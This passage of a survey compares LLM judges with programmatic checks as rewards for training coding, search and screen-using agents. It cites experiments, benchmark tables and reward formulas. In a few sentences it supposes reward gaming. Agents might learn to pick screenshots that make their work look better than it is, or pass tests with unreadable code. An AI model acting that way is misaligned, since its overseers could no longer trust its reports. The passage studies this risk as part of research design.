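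Because the two judges differed in both measures, the collapse doesn't show which measure matters more. Shum and colleagues argue for both with a derivation in which the score directly multiplies each update. But GSPO, like GRPO, uses scores relative to the group. Halving all of a well-calibrated judge's scores would make it poorly calibrated but leave the advantages unchanged. Calibration matters more when a developer adds the score to a test result, because the size of the score then determines how much influence the judge has.

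AUC can also overstate how useful a judge would be for group-based training, which requires telling good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. Shum and colleagues calculated AUC across attempts at all 500 problems together, so a judge could do well by recognising easy problems and scoring every attempt at them highly, even if it couldn't make that distinction. A developer choosing a judge for GRPO would do better to calculate AUC separately for each problem and average the results.

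### Search agents with and without a judge's score

A similar experiment covers agents that search the web, run code and read files. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on questions that have a known answer. One agent's reward depended only on whether its final answer was correct. Another's was

$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{model}}$$

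where $R_{\text{model}}$ is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for the agent's reasoning and use of tools. The judge doesn't see the correct answer. With $R_{\text{rule}}$ at 1 or 0, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.3, so it stays well below any correct one.

| Benchmark | Answer check alone | With the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (text tasks) | 34.0 | 36.9 |
| WebWalkerQA | 43.5 | 45.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (500 questions) | 6.8 | 10.0 |
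| xbench | 32.0 | 41.0 |
| HotpotQA | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| 2Wiki | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| Bamboogle | 61.6 | 72.8 |
| MuSiQue | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| MATH-500 | 90.8 | 92.2 |
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 94.1 |

The judge's score improved results on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, and the average gain across all 12 was 3.6 points. Performance on GSM8K fell slightly, although Fan and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent on every benchmark. On GAIA, the agent solved three more of the 103 tasks overall. It solved four more of the easiest tasks and two more of the hardest, but three fewer of medium difficulty.

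In a test on AIME 2024 and xbench, the agent did best when the judge's score had a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, and slightly worse at 0.5. Fan and colleagues suggest that a heavier weight makes the agent focus too much on its intermediate steps and too little on finishing. They didn't train an agent on the judge's score alone, so the experiment shows what a judge adds to an answer check but not whether a judge could replace one.

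The judge was trained on assessments by a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge of how to use tools, which the agent trained with only an answer check did not receive.

The judge was more useful when it also explained its criticism. In a third version, the agent read the judge's critique during training, tried each question again, and learned from both attempts. Its scores rose to 43.7 on GAIA and 76.8 on Bamboogle, although it received no critiques during testing. This version also trained on twice as many attempts per question, which may explain part of the gain.

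Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, give evidence from repeated runs, though for a robot and for mathematics, not for software agents. Their judge doesn't commit to one score. It considers the probability of every possible score and takes the average:

$$R = \sum_g p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

where $p(v_g)$ is the probability of score $v_g$ and $\phi(v_g)$ is its numerical value. A judge that is torn between 4 and 5 can then give 4.6, which avoids ties. On pairs of attempts at terminal tasks, an ordinary judge gave both the same score 26.7% of the time, and this one never did.

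Adding this score to a plain success reward let a robot-control model reach the same success rate with about 1.8 times fewer training steps and raised its final success rate from 69% to 76%, averaged over five runs. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, it reduced the number of steps by only about 10%, averaged over three runs. This may be because a robot's long attempt has visible stages that a judge can score, whereas the mathematics model received one extra score per answer.

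### Judges for agents that use a screen

Computer use is harder to judge because the decisive evidence is easy to miss. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a judge with 9 billion parameters that searches a long attempt for the important screenshots before analysing them. According to the paper, this is the first judge whose rewards worked at least as well for training agents as the environment's own rules. This result and the near tie between tests and judge in Shum and colleagues' experiment are evidence that a trained judge can sometimes replace a programmatic check.

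The form of the judge's reward also mattered. On tasks in a presentation program, the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B reached a test success rate of 33.6% when trained with a continuous score for the whole attempt, and 38.8% when the judge also scored individual steps. Comparing the environment's pass-or-fail rule with the judge's full reward therefore doesn't separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from the effect of its finer scoring.

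Other developers have changed how the judge gets its evidence. Hu and colleagues describe ProRe, in which a reasoning model decides what to check and a second agent looks it up in the live environment. This made the rewards more precise and the trained agents more successful. Another system, SmartSnap, trains the agent itself to complete the task and then collect screenshots that prove it did. A small judge can examine those few images instead of the whole recording. But an agent rewarded for its evidence might learn to choose screenshots that make its work look better than it is.

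### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Check | Judge and its evidence | Final measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ammanabrolu | Projects' own tests | None; models wrote other tests | Share of tests passed | Real tests best with partial credit, worst without |
| Wang and colleagues | Written by GPT-5 | General model; transcript, with or without database evidence | Three outside benchmarks | Combination best; no clear winner between the other two |
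| Shum and colleagues | Tests from public task collections | Trained on test results; whole attempt | Tests on five benchmarks | Combination best; the other two about equal |
| Fan and colleagues | Stored answers | Trained on a larger model's assessments; whole attempt without the answer | Stored answers, compared by a model | Combination better on 11 of 12 benchmarks |
| *SeekJudge* | Environment's own rules | Trained judge; selected screenshots | Success on test tasks | Judge at least equal to the rules |

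The quality of the check explains some of the disagreement. In Agent World Model, the code-only reward came from checks that a model had written for software with many small bugs, and those checks had trouble beating a judge. Microsoft's ThinkingBox produced clear gains with database checks on tasks that people had prepared carefully. A judge adds more when the check is poor, so a developer who compares a judge with a weak check may overestimate what the judge would add to a good one.

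Differences between judges can be much larger than the difference between a judge and a program, so an experiment with one arbitrary judge is weak evidence about judges in general. In Shum and colleagues' table, the agent trained with a good judge averaged 25.9 across the four benchmarks, compared with 25.5 for the agent trained on tests and 14.5 for the agent trained with a poor judge. Both judges started from the same model, but the poor one had learned from fewer and less varied examples.

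The evidence shown to the judge has a similarly large effect. In Agent World Model, replacing the judge with code changed the BFCLv3 score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, depending on the size of the agent. Keeping a judge and showing it the code's evidence added between 4.7 and 12.6 points, though partial credit may account for some of that. The transcript of a long attempt may not fit in the judge's context. Shum and colleagues found that a judge limited to 32,000 tokens could read only 12.5% of their coding attempts in full, while one with 128,000 could read 99.5%. Showing the judge less can sometimes help. In ZeroGUI, removing the agent's own messages made the judge more precise and the trained agent slightly better.

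The final measure can favour one training method. If the agents are evaluated with tests, the agent trained on tests has an advantage, so an agent trained with a judge has done well if it matches that score. An average can also hide damage to one kind of task, such as the refusals that Yue and Vance found. None of the experiments in the table had people assess the finished agents' work, so an agent that learned to pass the tests with unreadable code would have looked like a success.

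These comparisons are also limited to tasks that a program can score, such as repairing code, changing records and finding short answers. Better experimental design can't remove this limit, because a litigation memo or a board report has no programmatic reward to compare with the judge's.
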